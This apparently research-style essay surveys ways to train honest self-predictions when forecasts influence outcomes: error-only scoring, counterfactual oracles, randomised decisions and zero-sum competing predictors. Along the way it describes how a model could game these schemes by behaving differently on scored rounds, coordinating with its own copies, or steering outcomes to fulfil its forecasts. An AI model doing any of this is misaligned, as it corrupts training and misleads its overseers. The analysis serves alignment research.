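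A trainer can repeatedly train the model to forecast what happened after its last forecast, rather than letting it choose its forecast and the outcome together. With f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q, a first forecast of 0 leads to 0.2, then 0.28, then 0.312, and the sequence approaches one third. With f(q) = 1 − q, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and the forecasts keep alternating unless the trainer moves the forecast only part of the way each time. According to Hudson, the forecast in the hospital example would keep fluctuating around the 70 percent threshold under gradual training.

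### Scoring only the error

Another solution is to stop rewarding the model for reducing uncertainty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate outcomes in a setting that includes audits. Boeken and colleagues propose repeating the event, estimating the squared error and leaving uncertainty out of the score, a method that suits self-prediction especially well.

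Suppose the trainer takes a forecast q, runs n conversations in which the model has that same forecast in front of it, and finds that it recommends Lisbon in a share s of them. The penalty is

(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for random variation in the sample, so the average penalty is exactly (q − p)². With f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q, the honest forecast of one third now has an average penalty of 0, while a forecast of 0 has an average penalty of 0.04.

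A trainer can easily rerun a language model a hundred times, which nobody can do with an election or a stock market. Under this rule, a model that recommends Lisbon 60 percent of the time and forecasts 0.6 scores as well as one that always recommends Lisbon and forecasts 1. Becoming more predictable therefore doesn't improve the score of a model that already forecasts its own probabilities accurately. Training might still favour predictability in practice, because a model is more likely to misjudge a probability of 60 percent than one of 100 percent. The rule also gives a copying model a perfect score for any forecast, and it can't make an accurate forecast possible where none exists. Boeken and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data rather than on language models.

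### Hiding the prediction on scored rounds

If the forecast cannot affect the outcome, f(q) is the same number for every q. That number is the only accurate forecast, and a proper scoring rule rewards it. Binder and colleagues prevented any such effect by putting every prediction in a separate conversation. But people usually ask for a prediction in order to use it, and using it may change the outcome.

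Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest hiding only the predictions that earn a reward. Here an oracle is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Each time it answers, a random draw decides what happens next:

- **The draw hides the answer.** This happens only occasionally. Nobody reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
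- **The draw doesn't hide the answer.** The operators switch the oracle off with a reward of 0, and only then read what it said.

The oracle earns rewards only when nobody can react to its answer, so its best answer is a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle, because the forecast assumes that nobody reads it, and this is mostly false when people use it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms that this design removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, since the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward.

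A model trained on old records might learn to behave differently once people start to read its predictions. The random draw makes this harder. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that if the system can't foresee the draw, it can't tell while answering whether it is in training or in use.

One drawback is that the answers are often wrong when people can read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the draw hid the prediction, each company made its usual profit. When investors and customers saw the prediction, the company made 70 percent of its usual profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the usual profits almost perfectly. For a company that usually made 6, it would predict 6, but publishing that prediction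 would raise the profit to 7.8. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Training is also slow. If the draw hides one answer in twenty, the operators have to ask twenty questions for each one the oracle can learn from, and they can't use the answer to that one. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that operators would be tempted to reword the question and ask it again. If they did, they would be acting on nearly the same prediction they had just hidden, and the oracle would again have some influence over the outcome it was scored on.

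Other oracles can cause the same leak. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own prediction, but expects people to see the other's. Each therefore predicts the effect of the other's prediction, and the two can settle only on a pair of predictions that is a fixed point. A commenter on the post about random selection suggests that the companies could partly fix this by using the same random draw, so that both predictions are hidden at once.

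John_Maxwell points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that repeating a question can also lead to a fixed point by accident, if the system learns each time how people reacted to its last answer. He suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the prediction.

### When the hidden prediction is about the model itself

A trainer could use random hiding in the two-city example. The model first predicts its recommendation. In one round out of twenty, the trainer deletes the prediction before asking for the recommendation, then scores whether the two match. In the other rounds, the model can see its prediction but earns nothing for matching it. A contrarian could still predict correctly on the scored rounds, because it can't see a prediction to react to.

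But unlike a forecaster of company profits, this model can make the outcome easier to predict in scored rounds. Only in those rounds is the prediction missing when it recommends a city. If the reward trains its recommendations as well as its predictions, it can learn to recommend Lisbon whenever the prediction is missing and behave as before otherwise. The trainer would then have an accurate prediction of behaviour that occurs only in scored rounds. To avoid this, the trainer could let the reward adjust only the predictions, or hide the prediction in many unscored rounds too.

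Hiding the prediction also doesn't stop a model from coordinating with itself. If the model expects its copy in the other conversation to reason the same way, it can adopt a rule such as "choose the city that comes first in the alphabet" and match the copy's answer every time. A model that treats the other answer as already settled can only try to guess it.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle acausal if it takes account of this kind of connection between its choice and those of its copies, and causal if it considers only what its answer brings about. They warn that training may not distinguish the two, since they behave identically whenever coordination brings no benefit. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* states without qualification that such coordination defeats the counterfactual design. Binder and colleagues found no consistent sign of such coordination, so it remains an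 unconfirmed possibility for present models.

### Choosing the action at random

Some predictions concern what would happen after each of several actions. For example, a model might forecast how likely a traveller is to enjoy Lisbon and how likely she is to enjoy Prague before she chooses between them. If the forecasts affect her enjoyment only through her choice of city, they can't change how likely she is to enjoy either city once she goes there. This removes one kind of circularity but introduces another, because the forecasts influence which city she visits, and the trainer can score only the forecast for that city.

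Suppose she has a 50 percent chance of enjoying Lisbon and a 25 percent chance of enjoying Prague. If the model forecasts both chances accurately, she goes to Lisbon, and its average Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead puts her chance of enjoying Lisbon at 20 percent, she goes to Prague, where its accurate forecast of 25 percent has an average penalty of about 0.19. The false forecast for Lisbon adds no penalty because she never goes there. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, which Boeken and colleagues adapted.

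*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies the same problem in markets where experts take turns revising a forecast and each earns money for improving on the last one. A manager is choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert who believes the right figures are 70 and 80 can improve only the forecast for A, and will earn nothing if the manager hires B. The expert therefore has a reason to lower the forecast for B to below 70 percent, so that the manager hires A.

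Their solution is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the traveller goes to Lisbon with probability 0.9 and to Prague with probability 0.1. If the model's average scores would be L in Lisbon and P in Prague, its overall average is

0.9 × L/0.9 + 0.1 × P/0.1 = L + P.

The probabilities cancel out, so the model gains nothing by changing them. It does best by forecasting honestly for both cities.

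Chen and colleagues prove that scoring can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must therefore be willing to do something she thinks is a bad idea. She can make that very unlikely, but if she goes to Prague one time in a thousand, she has to multiply the score by a thousand when she does. The amount she might have to pay grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

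### Two predictors in competition

Hudson avoids the random choice by using at least two predictors and making their scores sum to zero. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If two predictors forecast honestly, both receive 0 whichever city the traveller visits, so neither gains by sending her somewhere easier to predict.

Suppose she goes to whichever city gets the highest forecast from either predictor. If one predictor gives her only a 20 percent chance of enjoying Lisbon, the other's honest forecast of 50 percent still sends her there, and the dishonest predictor's Brier penalty is 0.09 higher than its rival's. If one exaggerates her chance of enjoying Prague to 60 percent, she goes to Prague, and the exaggeration raises that predictor's penalty by about 0.12. If both understate Lisbon in the same way, she goes to Prague and each scores 0. But either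 could then gain 0.09 by forecasting Lisbon honestly, so this isn't an equilibrium.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker gets her preferred option and the predictors are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, though they don't always have a positive incentive to be accurate. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result. The main proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities. If they shared a mistaken belief, neither would lose points to the other for it.

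In the experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the training exploit the forecasts' effect on that choice. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker did better.

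A predictor can compete against a copy of itself. Hudson trained a network against an identical copy, treating the copy's forecasts as fixed during training, and also against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off some of the network's units. In a second experiment, which began with networks that had already learned to manipulate, competition between slightly different versions reversed that behaviour faster and further than removing the incentive alone. Hudson suggests that small disagreements gave the more accurate version an incentive to have its forecast tested. These were toy problems, and Hudson names tests on more complex environments and real data as the next step.

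### Do the results hold if the predictor also acts?

In the work on decision markets and competing predictors, someone other than the predictor chooses the action. If a trainer picks the city at random to apply the method of Chen and colleagues, the model is no longer predicting its own choice. The method can elicit honest predictions of whether a traveller will enjoy Lisbon, but not of whether the model would have recommended Lisbon.

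The competition method only partly transfers to this case. Suppose model A recommends a city, and both A and a rival, B, predict which one. Each scores 1 point for a correct prediction and loses 1 point if the other is correct. If A can't see its prediction when it acts, and B knows A's policy as well as A does, their best guesses are right equally often. A then gains nothing by always recommending Lisbon, so this is better than rewarding A's accuracy alone.

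If A can see its own prediction and B can't, A has an incentive to be unpredictable to everyone else. It can toss a coin to choose a city, predict that city, and then recommend it. A is right every time and B only half the time, so A's average reward is 0.5, compared with 0 if it always recommended Lisbon. A trainer who hoped to reward self-knowledge would instead be rewarding A for making a random choice that B can't see.

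An expert who recommends an action and also forecasts its result is a closer parallel to a model that acts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments make such an expert honest about both. Paying for accuracy alone would favour recommending the action whose result is easiest to forecast. As Hudson describes their earlier work, the solution is to pay the expert in proportion to the outcome's value to the decision-maker, who must therefore say how much each outcome is worth to her.

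Boeken and colleagues show that she can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as the largest possible bonus is less than the difference in value between any two actions. The same limit would keep a bonus for self-prediction from distorting a model's recommendations. Suppose one of the cities always suits the traveller better, by at least 0.1, but the model can't identify it until after making its prediction. If the bonus for a correct prediction is less than 0.1, the model never gains by recommending the worse city to make its prediction come true.
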